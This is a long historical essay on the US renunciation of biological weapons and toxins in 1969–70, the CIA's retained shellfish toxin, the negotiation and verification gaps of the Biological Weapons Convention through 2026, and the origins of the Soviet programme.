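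Direct evidence shows that officials wanted to protect chemical weapons. Laird told the council that it was falling into "a bad trap" by discussing chemical and biological warfare together, because opponents of biological warfare then opposed chemical warfare as well. He feared that the country was about to lose its chemical capability. The government could hope to defend chemical weapons, which he considered necessary, by renouncing biological weapons, which he considered useless. The first instruction in NSDM 35 was to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare." In Mauroni's view, Nixon intended to keep and modernise chemical weapons while eliminating the biological programme, but Congress and others never learned to separate the two, and the modernisation ran into severe difficulties.

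Finally, hardly anyone had much to lose from giving up biological weapons. The programme was small, and Kissinger observed in October that its low priority was "a form of tacit arms control." Vannoy said that the Chiefs would fight to keep a lethal chemical capability, but Wheeler gave up on biological weapons within the hour.

Some of these explanations account for why Nixon ended the programme, and others for why he announced it. If he had cared only about the weapons' lack of military value, he could have let the decaying stockpile run down in secret and kept his options open. Instead, he renounced the weapons in public, with a statement designed to show leadership. Public relations and diplomacy explain that choice much better than anything in the military analysis does.

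## Toxins and defensive research: what the renunciation covered

Nixon publicly promised to confine biological research to "defensive measures such as immunization and safety measures." The same day, he approved a classified order, NSDM 35. The text that the National Security Council sent to the agencies set the same limit but also let them study "those offensive aspects" of biological agents "necessary to determine what defensive measures are required."

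The extra sentence had a sensible purpose, because a scientist who designs a vaccine or a detector has to know which organisms an enemy might choose and how they would behave in an attack. But the same knowledge can help someone plan an attack, and NSDM 35 did not define "necessary". It set no limit on quantities, listed no forbidden experiments and did not specify whether the work could be secret. The Defense Department, which ran the programme, had to judge for itself what research was necessary.

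Officials had foreseen the difficulty. The National Security Council's *U.S. Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents*, another copy of the minutes of Kissinger's October meeting, records that the group sent the main report back to its drafters partly to clarify the distinction between offensive and defensive research. Under a National Security Council draft of the president's decision, a group from several agencies would have checked the Pentagon's plans for defensive research. The final order omitted this check and instead required the Under Secretaries Committee, a body of senior officials from the main departments, to review the whole programme once a year.

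### The gap for toxins

Neither Nixon's announcement nor NSDM 35 mentioned toxins. If the government classed toxins with the chemical weapons it was keeping, the army could go on making toxins and threatening to retaliate with them.

*The New York Times* soon reported that the agencies disagreed about which category toxins belonged to. A State Department catalogue lists a paper that the Defense Department prepared on the story. Meanwhile, scientists at Fort Detrick, whose work on living agents had just lost its purpose, reportedly rewrote their research proposals to focus on toxins.

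Nixon ordered a second review. In the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 85*, the White House asked the agencies to set out the possible policies on toxins and the arguments for and against each. The agencies came up with three options, which differed in how they treated toxins made by living organisms and the same toxins made by chemical synthesis.

| Option | Toxins made by organisms | Toxins made by chemical synthesis | Supported by |
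|---|---|---|---|
| I | Keep | Keep | Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| II | Renounce | Keep | DuBridge |
| III | Renounce | Renounce | Gerard Smith, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency |

DuBridge had spoken against biological weapons in November, but he now wanted to leave the Defense Department some freedom. DuBridge (1970), in *Memorandum From the President's Science Adviser*, argued that Option II would satisfy most critics, because the army would have no further military need for the biological plant at Pine Bluff. He thought a complete ban would do little more for public opinion and would restrict the department's future work. He also pointed out that toxins are chemical substances, so banning synthetic ones might make it unclear which chemicals the government allowed.

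Smith (1970), in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, noted that the United States already had lethal chemical weapons for retaliation and found the military case for adding toxins unpersuasive. He expected keeping toxins to do serious political damage. It would undermine the good effect of the November announcement and even its credibility, make it harder to win support for the British draft treaty, and complicate ratification of the Geneva Protocol. He also warned that American interest in toxins might encourage other countries to take them up, a proliferation argument that officials had hardly used three months earlier.

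Meselson made a similar case directly to Kissinger in *What Policy for Toxins?* (Meselson, 1970), a paper he sent to the White House on 20 January. It recommended grouping toxins with biological weapons. In his covering letter, Meselson predicted that the country would lose "nothing of important value" by doing so. Kissinger reportedly changed his mind during the review and came to favour the complete ban.

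Nixon chose Option III and announced it on 14 February 1970. The formal order, NSDM 44, followed on 20 February. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *United States Policy on Toxins*, the order renounced the offensive production, stockpiling and use of chemical and biological toxins and limited military research on them to defence.

The White House explained the decision partly by noting that a plant that makes toxins in quantity from living organisms looks much like one that makes biological weapons. If the United States kept such a plant running, other governments could not tell which it was producing and would have no reason to believe that the biological programme had ended.

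That explanation is persuasive against Option I but much less so against Option II, under which the army would have closed the biological plant and made any toxins it produced in a chemical one. The case for renouncing all toxins, however they were made, rests more on Smith's point about credibility. Under Option II the United States would have reserved the right to use the same toxins it had renounced, as long as they were made chemically rather than biologically. Anyone who already doubted the November announcement would have taken that as proof that Washington was looking for a way around it.

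### What the government counted as defence

A year after the announcement, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of United States Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) reported that officials had cut the budget for offensive biological research from $3.5 million in the 1970 financial year to nothing in 1971. Spending on defence against biological agents rose from $4.2 million to $6.6 million, and total research spending fell from $20.4 million to $17.5 million.

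A further $6 million a year went on what the group called general biological investigations, which included an enemy's potential to produce agents, the techniques an enemy might use to spread them, and how organisms behave in the air. The army had spent $6.1 million on this category in the year Nixon ended the offensive programme, and the category now made up about a third of the research budget. Laboratories also kept small quantities of biological agents and toxins for research. NSDM 35 permitted all of this, but a foreign analyst could not have told from the figures whether the army was studying an enemy's weapons or keeping up its own skills.

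In March 1970 a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee (1970) wrote to Meselson for his opinion on where the limit on defensive research should be. It asked whether the danger of a deliberate attack differed enough from natural disease to need its own research programme, whether such a programme should screen organisms for their potential as weapons, and whether all the work could be open.

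In a paper dated 10 July, Meselson opposed both secret research and any attempt to develop new agents. He addressed the best argument for such work, that the country cannot defend itself against a weapon it has not imagined. If somebody could create an agent against which gas masks gave no protection, a defence planner might want American scientists to try to make it first, so that the army would know whether to buy protective suits. Meselson replied that the army could buy the suits anyway, and was already developing such equipment against chemical weapons. Masks, suits and filtered shelters work against many agents, so their designers do not need to know the exact properties of each one.

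He thought that developing new agents, even for defense, would be dangerous in three ways. A dangerous organism might escape from the laboratory. The research would advance the technology of biological warfare and might give better weapons to people who had not renounced them. Foreign governments would also stop believing in the renunciation, especially if the work was secret. He noted that a senior White House official had told the press in February that there would be "no need for secret research in this field."

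The argument is weaker for vaccines than for protective suits. A vaccine usually protects against one disease, and sometimes only against some strains of it, so researchers may need the actual organism to test the vaccine. Meselson did not address this case in his paper, and it became the hardest to judge thirty years later.

The government's position on secrecy ended up fairly close to Meselson's. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group wanted the programme to be as open as security allowed, "to achieve the greatest political advantage." It identified only one area of research that might need to stay secret, the performance of detectors and alarms, since an enemy who knew their limits could evade them. It also wanted to protect intelligence about foreign programmes and studies of American vulnerability. Records of the old offensive programme would remain classified because other countries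 could use them to start their own.

### Destroying the stockpile

NSDM 35 asked Laird only for recommendations about the stocks and did not order the army to destroy them. In his December 2001 article *Bioterror*, Meselson put the stocks at about 10,000 gallons of liquid incapacitating agents, half a ton of dried lethal agents, about eighty tons of fungi for use against wheat and rice, and about 100,000 munitions, some of which held only harmless substitutes. He did not consider this very extensive, and explained that the army had not needed large stocks because Pine Bluff had a large production capacity on standby.

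The future of Pine Bluff's biological plant therefore mattered at least as much as the stockpile. By mid-1970 Kissinger's staff had dropped their earlier idea of keeping the plant ready for production. *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* suggested that the government announce that the plant would leave the military programme for good and not be "mothballed for future programs."

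Fort Detrick caused more argument. The Joint Chiefs and the army wanted to keep it running at half capacity, while civilian Pentagon officials wanted to give the laboratories to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare and move the defensive programme elsewhere. The health department wanted the laboratories and extra money to run them, but the budget office would approve only the laboratories. Everyone agreed that the Department of Agriculture should get the buildings where scientists had studied plant diseases.

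By November 1970 the army still had not begun to destroy the stocks. Under a new environmental law, the Defense Department first had to submit a statement of the likely effects, and other departments had to review the plans. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group worried that people would see the delay as deliberate "foot dragging" or as a sign that the United States meant to keep some of its agents in secret. The group estimated that destroying the stocks would cost $11.5 million and take about a year at the largest sites. General Wheeler had put the cost of keeping the weapons at $7 million a year.

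The army destroyed most of its biological weapons stocks in 1971 and 1972 and the last of its crop disease agents early in 1973. The government turned the Pine Bluff plant into a centre for toxicological research and much of Fort Detrick into a cancer research centre. The army kept its medical laboratory for infectious diseases at Fort Detrick, so military scientists continued defensive research on the same site as the civilian cancer researchers.

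Other countries could observe these conversions. A production plant is large, and a government that has handed one to civilian scientists cannot easily take it back unnoticed. Small quantities of agent are easier to hide. Guhin had suggested inviting international observers to watch the destruction and perhaps setting up an international laboratory at Fort Detrick. But an observer at Pine Bluff could only have confirmed that the army destroyed what it brought out of the stores, not that it had brought out everything.

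The continuing checks were internal to the US government, and the officials responsible could check only what they knew about. John Irwin, the chairman of the Under Secretaries Committee, told Nixon in February 1971 that his committee would keep monitoring the programme and report again that November (Irwin, 1971, *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Program*).

### The toxins that the CIA kept

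On 20 May 1975, people searching a little-used CIA storeroom found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom. Five years earlier, Nixon had ordered the government to get rid of such stocks. Senator Frank Church, whose select committee was already investigating the intelligence agencies, made the toxins the subject of its first public hearings that September.

Colby (1975) said in *Statement by W. E. Colby Director of Central Intelligence* that since 1952 the CIA had had an agreement with a division at Fort Detrick that developed biological agents and toxins for clandestine use. One early aim was to replace the cyanide pills that American agents carried in case of capture. Colby knew of only one operation for which the CIA had issued the toxin, Gary Powers's flight over the Soviet Union in a U-2 spy plane in 1960. Powers carried it on a pin inside a silver dollar and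 did not use it. By the late 1960s the project had shrunk to little more than keeping a stockpile, and no more than two or three CIA officers at a time had access to it.

According to Colby, the army destroyed the rest of the CIA's stock in 1970. A branch chief kept the shellfish toxin on his own authority after talking to the officer in charge of the project. The branch chief said the toxin had been so difficult and expensive to isolate that it made no sense to destroy it, particularly as there would be no future supply. When his superior later told him to have Fort Detrick destroy the CIA's materials, he passed on the instruction but left out the toxin, which was by then in Washington. Both officers agreed they had told nobody above them.

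The branch chief, Nathan Gordon, told the Church Committee he had never heard that the CIA's director or the head of its clandestine service had ordered the stock destroyed. He also said he had accepted a stockpile of 5 grams, less than half of what the searchers found. Two days after Nixon's toxin announcement, he had dictated a draft memorandum for the director titled "Contingency Plan for Stockpile of Biological Warfare Agents." He clearly understood that the new policy affected the material, even if he never heard of an order to destroy it.

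Secrecy had made it easier for the order to fail. Richard Helms, the CIA director in 1970, testified that NSDM 44 was too secret to show to junior staff, including the people who handled the agents. By contrast, Edward Schantz, who had worked on shellfish toxin at the Defense Department, told the Church Committee that staff there had received the substance of the order in writing. A Pentagon official told the committee that the six laboratories at Fort Detrick had been under instructions since 9 January 1970 to list all their biological agents and munitions, and later their toxins.

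In the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976), the senator called the storage illegal and asked how "such a serious act of insubordination" could go unnoticed for so long. He also said the storage had broken an international commitment for five years. That was an exaggeration, because the United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention only in 1972, and the convention came into force two months before the discovery.

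The agency presented the affair as a lapse by middle-ranking staff. Colby said the right controls had existed but nobody had applied them. Helms called it "an aberration", according to Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons*. The same storeroom held other poisons that the agency considered exempt from the president's order because it did not regard them as general weapons of war.

The evidence favours the CIA on intent. Nobody showed that its leaders had planned to keep a biological arsenal, and 11 grams was not a military stockpile. But the case showed that the renunciation was hard to check. Neither the annual reviews nor any foreign government found the toxin. It came to light because Colby had told his staff to report questionable activities and one officer did so.

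### The biodefence projects of 2001

In 2001 *New York Times* reporters Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad revealed three secret American projects in their book *Germs* and in later articles. One agency had built a partial copy of a small Soviet biological bomb. Another had built a simulated weapons plant. The third project was an attempt to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists said could defeat their country's standard vaccine in animals.

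The government defended all three as defensive and legal, arguing that the country had to understand a threat to protect itself. Officials wanted to know how well the Soviet device worked, how easily a small group could build a plant without attracting attention, and whether the vaccine American troops received would work against the new strain. The Convention bans agents only in types and quantities without a "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful" justification, so a small sample for testing a vaccine fits its wording fairly well.

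Critics objected most to the bomb. The Convention separately bans weapons and delivery systems designed to use biological agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict," with no exception for defence. Critics read this as barring a country from building a copy of an enemy's bomb, even if it may study the enemy's disease. The government's best answer is that an incomplete copy, made for tests, was not designed for hostile purposes. The dispute is then about whether a device's purpose depends on its original design, which is all outsiders can examine, or on the intentions of the people who copied it.

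American analysts had not given the Soviets the same benefit of the doubt. In their February 1969 estimate, they had taken ambiguous Soviet experiments with vaccines and a toxin as signs of weapons development. If they had found a secret Soviet copy of an American biological bomb, a model weapons plant and an effort to make a vaccine-resistant strain, they would surely have drawn the same conclusion with more confidence.

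Meselson did not accuse the government of breaking the Convention. He thought it difficult to judge the defensive value of the projects without more detail, and argued that Congress and the public should at least know where such work took place, what it involved and why it was necessary. He warned that when the facts came out only through a leak, other governments could use them to justify provocative or prohibited work of their own. He also saw no high-level group with both the authority to oversee all the secret projects and the knowledge to judge whether each was legitimate, useful and safe. The draft order of November 1969 had included a limited version of such oversight, covering only the Pentagon's research, but the final order left it out.

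## How the renunciation led to a treaty without inspections

Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons before Nixon renounced them. On 10 July 1969 Fred Mulley, a Foreign Office minister, presented a draft to the disarmament conference in Geneva. It covered only biological weapons. The British government thought countries could already agree to go beyond the Geneva Protocol on these, whereas chemical weapons raised harder problems and international opinion on them was less clear.

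The Soviet Union wanted one treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, and later in 1969 it and its allies proposed their own draft. Many non-aligned countries also preferred a single treaty, because armies had used chemical weapons far more than biological ones, and a treaty on biological weapons alone might reduce the pressure on governments to give up chemical weapons. The demand also embarrassed the United States, which was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and meant to keep its nerve agents.

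A week before Mulley presented his draft, the American ambassador to the talks, James Leonard, read out a message from Nixon that did not mention the British idea. Leonard told the conference that "we are not clear in our own minds" whether a separate biological treaty was desirable. According to CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), a chronology of that month's diplomacy, the message also left out a sentence Nixon had approved about the horror that chemical and biological warfare aroused. The omission was apparently accidental, but sources in Washington took it as a sign of growing doubt about the whole subject.

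### Why Moscow accepted a separate treaty

After Nixon's renunciation in November 1969, the United States supported the British approach, since a ban would not require it to give up any weapons it had not already renounced. Kissinger's spring 1971 memorandum to Nixon, *Negotiation of a Convention Banning Biological Weapons*, reported Secretary of State Rogers's view that a treaty "would bind other countries to the position we have already adopted unilaterally."

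Even after the renunciation, Soviet delegates kept demanding a combined treaty throughout 1970 and at the opening of the 1971 session. But on 30 March 1971, sixteen months after Nixon's announcement, they submitted a draft that covered only biological weapons and toxins. *Germ warfare pact nearer* (1971), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, called this a sudden change after two years of Soviet criticism of the British draft.

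Guhin suggested a reason in a note to Kissinger the same day, *Shift in Soviet CBW Arms Control Position at Geneva*. The Soviet ambassador, Alexei Roshchin, had hinted that Moscow could change its position once the United States ratified the Geneva Protocol, which covers both chemical and biological weapons. Guhin inferred that the Soviets now expected ratification fairly soon. If so, they were too optimistic, since it took almost four more years. The Soviet draft also committed its parties to negotiate in good faith on chemical weapons, so Moscow could say it was postponing its demand on those weapons rather than abandoning it.

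Soviet politics may also have influenced the timing. On 30 March the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, announced a "peace programme" to a Communist Party congress in Moscow, and a treaty that the Americans already wanted was an easy way to show progress. It is also possible, given the secret programme that followed, that Soviet leaders did not expect the treaty to restrain them. The American papers of 1971 do not establish which motive mattered most. They do show that the renunciation made a treaty easy for Washington to accept, but there is less evidence that it persuaded Moscow.

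### What Britain lost in the final draft

The Americans agreed to negotiate from the Soviet text. On 5 August 1971 the United States submitted a draft, and the Soviet Union and six of its associates submitted an identical one. Britain refused to sponsor either. CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*, a catalogue of documents and press cuttings, includes a *Financial Times* headline from the next day: "UK refuses to sponsor germ war ban draft."

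| Subject | British draft, July 1969 | Treaty, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Bans use in any circumstances | Bans the weapons but has no article against use |
| Research | Bans research aimed at production | Bans development but does not mention research for weapons |
| Toxins | Does not mention them | Covers them, whatever their origin |
| Destruction of stocks | Within three months | Within nine months |
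| Complaint that a country has used the weapons | UN Secretary-General investigates | Security Council decides whether to investigate |
| Complaint about secret production | Security Council decides whether to investigate | Security Council decides whether to investigate |

The missing article on use mattered because many governments had joined the Geneva Protocol while reserving the right to retaliate in kind. The British draft would have overridden those reservations. According to Hansard (1971), the record of the British Parliament, the Labour MP Greville Janner asked the government in November 1971 to have the ban on use restored, along with the Secretary-General's investigations. The minister Joseph Godber replied that the text was "the best available compromise" and that reopening it could put the treaty at risk.

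Rogers told Nixon that the treaty did not need an article on use, because a country that may not possess a weapon cannot lawfully use it. That seems right, at least for the treaty's members. Their later conferences removed most of the remaining doubt by declaring that any use would violate Article I.

The change to investigations did more practical damage. Britain had wanted the Security Council to pass a standing resolution asking the Secretary-General to investigate any complaint of use without delay, so that nobody would have to win a vote during a crisis. The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018) notes that the Security Council and the General Assembly endorsed a similar mechanism in 1988, which lets the Secretary-General investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. But even the British draft left the Security Council to deal with a country that made the weapons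 in secret and never used them.

Britain's text also left out toxins. The final treaty bans them "whatever their origin or method of production," as Nixon had done in February 1970.

### What the treaty requires

Article I defines the ban by purpose. It forbids any biological agent or toxin whose type or quantity a party cannot justify by peaceful work, such as making vaccines. The treaty contains no list of forbidden organisms and sets no maximum amounts. A laboratory may keep a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine, but not to make a weapon. This wording covers organisms nobody had discovered or created in 1972, but an outsider who finds the bacterium still has to work out why the laboratory has it.

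The parties promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain these agents, or weapons designed to deliver them. In *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological …*, a legal introduction to the treaty, the international lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov reads those words as giving up reciprocity, so that a country that suffers a biological attack may not build its own biological weapons in response. The treaty therefore committed every party to the restriction that Nixon had accepted for the United States alone.

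Article II requires each party to destroy its stocks or convert them to peaceful uses, but does not require anyone to witness this. Article III bans helping anyone else to acquire the weapons, and Article IV requires each government to enforce the ban on its own territory. A party that wants to leave must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, and explain which "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. A rival's violation would presumably qualify, so a government could regain its freedom to rearm fairly quickly, though it would have to announce its withdrawal.

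A party that suspects cheating can first consult the others. If that fails, it can complain to the Security Council under Article VI and submit its evidence. The other parties must then cooperate with any investigation that "the Security Council may initiate" (treaty text, website of Kenya's interior ministry, 2024). The Council does not have to investigate, and any of its five permanent members can veto a decision to do so. Three of them, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, sponsored the treaty or served as its depositaries. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes, but the Council has seldom applied that rule. A draft Security Council resolution stressed the "particular need for urgency" in investigating possible use, but no resolution could have removed the veto, which is part of the Charter.

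No country used Article VI until 2022, when Russia complained about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine and the UN Security Council voted down its request for an investigation.

### From signature to entry into force

The UN General Assembly approved the text on 16 December 1971 by 110 votes to none, with one abstention. The Soviet government wanted Nixon to attend the signing. In the US State Department's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation*, Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, presses Kissinger for an answer because his government is asking him for one. Kissinger says he has strongly recommended to Nixon that he attend. At the time, they were discussing dates in March.

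Governments signed the treaty on 10 April 1972 in London, Moscow and Washington, and Nixon spoke at the Washington ceremony. Shortly afterwards he and Kissinger talked for 22 minutes in the Oval Office. The archivists' list of topics, in the Miller Center's *Conversation No. 705-13* (1972), is mostly about Vietnam and Nixon's coming trip to Moscow. The entries on the treaty cover the ceremony, Nixon's remarks there about relations between great powers, and the press coverage, but not the treaty's terms. Nixon seems to have valued the treaty that day mainly as an occasion for US–Soviet diplomacy.

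The Senate took more than two years to consent to the new treaty. According to historians at the US State Department, the 1969 renunciation was meant to lead to ratification of the Geneva Protocol. But senators would not accept the administration's claim that the Protocol allowed tear gas and herbicides, and the Foreign Relations Committee held the new treaty back until the two sides settled the argument. Laird had wanted to keep biological weapons separate from the dispute over chemical ones, but the dispute delayed the biological treaty as well.

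President Ford's administration ended the deadlock in December 1974. It kept its reading of the Protocol but gave up, as a matter of policy, most first use of herbicides and tear gas in war. The Senate then approved both treaties unanimously on 16 December. Ford ratified them in January 1975, and the Biological Weapons Convention entered into force on 26 March, after 22 governments, including its three depositaries, had ratified it.

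### Why nobody insisted on inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention provided only for consultation and complaints, while other arms control treaties of the period had some means of checking compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspected nuclear material under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the first US–Soviet agreements on strategic nuclear weapons relied on satellites and other equipment that could count missiles from a distance.

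Kissinger's 1971 memorandum shows that the British draft did not provide for on-site verification, so the Soviet Union never had to refuse it. A common explanation for the lack of inspections is that the Soviets would have rejected them. They very probably would have, since they had resisted foreign inspectors on their territory in earlier arms control talks, and Britain may have left inspections out because it expected a refusal. But nobody found out what Moscow would have accepted, or what the United States might have offered in exchange.

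A technical explanation has more direct support. Kissinger wrote that any effective inspections would have to be "extraordinarily intrusive," for the United States as much as for the Soviet Union. Satellite photographs can reveal a missile silo but cannot distinguish a vaccine plant from a weapons plant. Inspectors would need to enter the plant, examine its equipment and records, and probably talk to its staff. They might still disagree about what they had found, because the treaty defines a violation by purpose. American officials did not want Soviet inspectors to have that kind of access to American laboratories and companies.

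Verification was difficult but not impossible. In the 1990s, UN inspectors working outside the Biological Weapons Convention exposed a biological programme that Iraq's government had denied. The Security Council had imposed those inspections on a defeated country, which somewhat supports Kissinger's point about intrusiveness. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is better evidence against his point, because its members agreed to routine inspections of ordinary chemical plants. However, its inspectors work from lists of chemicals and quantities, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable lists.

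The final explanation is that the United States had little reason to hold out for inspections after it had disarmed. Kissinger told Nixon that all the agencies considered the complaints procedure adequate for biological weapons because the weapons had "questionable utility." These agencies included the Joint Chiefs, who helped write the negotiating instructions. In October 1969, the Chiefs' spokesman had warned that the country had no means of discovering a foreign capability without inspections.

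The same invented numbers that illustrated the 1969 decision can show why the demand for inspections weakened. Suppose there is an even chance that the rival has biological weapons. The Chiefs thought American weapons were worth keeping only against an armed rival. On their numbers, keeping the weapons is worth +2 if the rival is armed and −3 if it is not, and renouncing them is worth 0. Without knowing whether the rival is armed, they should renounce the weapons, because keeping them is worth −0.5 on average. With perfect inspections, they could keep the weapons only when the rival was armed, for an average of 1. Inspections are therefore worth up to 1 unit to them. On the critics' numbers, the United States should renounce the weapons whatever the inspectors find, so inspections are worth nothing to that decision.

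This reasoning overlooks the other uses a government has for the information. If American officials had known that the Soviet Union was building an arsenal, they could have bought more vaccines and detectors, confronted Moscow or asked their allies to do so. Kissinger's memorandum mentions none of this. It addresses only whether the United States needed inspections to be safe without its own biological weapons, a question the government had already answered in 1969.

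Low American interest and the intrusiveness of inspections therefore explain their omission from the treaty better than a Soviet refusal that nobody tested. The two reasons reinforced each other. Officials might have accepted foreign inspectors in American laboratories if they had feared or wanted biological weapons, but they thought the weapons were of little use to anybody.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

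In 1986 the treaty's members agreed to exchange information each year about their laboratories and defensive programmes. These declarations are politically but not legally binding, and nobody checks them. In 1991 the members set up a group of experts to study verification, and in 1994 they created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate. Its mandate was to draft proposals, "including possible verification measures," for a legally binding agreement (Dando and Whitby, 2025).

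By 2001 the group had a long draft protocol. Governments would have had to declare certain sites, including some where people worked on defence against biological weapons. Staff of a new international organisation would have visited some of those sites, and a member could have asked for an investigation of a suspected violation.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He argued that it would not improve verification of compliance, would do little to deter countries that wanted biological weapons, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The Bush administration worried about its biodefence work and about visitors learning the methods of drug and biotechnology companies.

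These objections are consistent if honest governments would show inspectors their real laboratories while dishonest ones hid theirs. Inspections would then expose the secrets of countries that complied with the treaty without catching those that violated it. Supporters of the protocol answered that it did not have to catch every violator. A government with a secret programme would have had to make false declarations and keep them consistent for years, and visitors or foreign intelligence services might have noticed a mistake. This would have been a modest improvement on the existing treaty.

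Other governments disliked parts of the draft too, but the talks stopped when the United States withdrew its support. In December it proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the members suspended their review conference for a year. The three secret biodefence projects *The New York Times* had described in September were examples of work a government might be reluctant to declare.

### The talks since 2022

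Members did not formally negotiate on verification again for 21 years. In 2022 their review conference created a working group to consider ways to strengthen the treaty, including compliance and verification. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a result.

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain how the system would work. Software might find inconsistencies between a government's declarations and its trade records or scientific publications, but it could not inspect a laboratory that the government kept closed. Members would still have to agree on who would supply the data and who would judge suspicious results.

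The working group made only modest progress in February 2026, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). Its next session, in August, was more productive. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, describes objections from Iran and Russia in recent sessions, and American delegates' questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, including almost all the text on what future verification talks might cover. The agreed text remains provisional until they accept the whole document.

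The draft report would establish bodies to advise on science and promote cooperation, but it would not create inspections. It would pass verification to another working group open to all members, and delegates still disagree about whether that group could discuss legally binding measures. If delegates adopt the report, they will be agreeing to negotiate about verification, roughly as earlier delegates did in 1994.

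The United Nations' *Session Program* (2026) schedules the group's last five days for 7 to 11 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates by video on the opening day that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding." In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Guthrie writes that some delegates were already wondering whether to pursue the work elsewhere, and suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol as an obvious choice. The Protocol would suit investigations of alleged use, but it does not ban making or keeping the weapons.

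## The secret Soviet programme and the explanations for it

The United Nations approved the text of the Biological Weapons Convention in December 1971. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that at almost the same time the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet offensive programme. Soviet diplomats signed the treaty four months later. The programme became illegal when the treaty came into force in March 1975, and the Russian government later admitted that the programme had continued until March 1992.

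Russia still keeps most of the papers on the programme secret. Much of what outsiders know comes from people who worked in its supposedly civilian branch. The US-based researchers Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists for a history they published in 2012. These scientists knew their own laboratories well, but none had the clearance to learn why the leadership had expanded the programme or how the generals meant to use the weapons.

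### What existed before 1969

The Soviet programme was fifteen years older than the American one. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces it to a secret decree of 1928. The head of the army's chemical weapons agency had just reported that a small Moscow laboratory had shown biological warfare to be feasible. In 1937 the deputy director of the army's biological institute caught plague during a vaccine experiment, travelled to Moscow and infected two other people. All three died, and the government moved the institute to an island in a lake far from the capital. The following year Marshal Kliment Voroshilov said publicly that the Soviet Union was "fully prepared" to use gas or germs if its enemies did. His colleagues thought this was a serious indiscretion.

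During the Second World War the Soviet army put more effort into vaccines than into weapons. Offensive work revived in the late 1940s, after Soviet troops had captured scientists from Japan's biological warfare unit in Manchuria and Moscow had learned of the joint American, British and Canadian programmes. Theodor Rosebury, an American scientist who had worked on the wartime US programme, also contributed unintentionally by publishing an article and a book on biological warfare. Some of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought these publications did more than anything else to persuade the Soviet government to expand its programme in the 1950s. If they were right, American work had encouraged a rival in the way Meselson and his colleagues later warned about.

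The military set up a virus institute near Zagorsk, outside Moscow, and a production institute at Sverdlovsk in the Urals, where staff began work in 1949. Zilinskas lists nine agents that the programme had turned into weapons before it took up genetic engineering, including those that cause anthrax, plague and smallpox. The American analysts who saw signs of weapons development in February 1969 were right, but the programme had begun about forty years earlier.

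Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in the Soviet programme, recalled that it had achieved so little in the late 1960s that military commanders considered closing it. Many of them thought that nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary, and Nixon's advisers would soon conclude the same about the US programme. Soviet biology was also weak. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Stalin to suppress genetics, and the ban lasted until 1964. Some of Lysenko's followers still ran laboratories after that.

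One sign that the leadership was interested in the programme at the time is a top-secret decree of 17 August 1967. According to Raymond Garthoff, a former American intelligence analyst quoted by Zilinskas, the decree reviewed evidence of a successful American chemical and biological programme and called for Soviet preparations to match it. Garthoff found the decree in an archive index but could not get the text, so it is unclear how much of it concerned biological weapons.

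### The decisions in Moscow

Zilinskas credits two men with rescuing the programme. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted and politically ambitious biochemist. He became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, at about 36, and soon afterwards a scientific adviser to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. He knew that Western biologists were learning to isolate and manipulate genes and that the Soviet Union was far behind. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the Central Committee that the country had to apply the new biology to weapons, and that this would take the same kind of long-term commitment that had produced the Soviet atomic bomb.

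Ovchinnikov's colleagues doubted that he cared much about weapons. They thought he wanted money and influence for Soviet biology and knew how to get them. He supposedly remarked that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is genuine.

The other man was General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor who had directed the biological programme since the 1950s and had to defend it against generals who wanted to close it. Ovchinnikov's proposal gave him a reason to continue it, because the new methods might solve the problems that had made the old weapons disappointing. Brezhnev took little interest in military details and left such choices largely to the Defence Ministry, where Smirnov worked.

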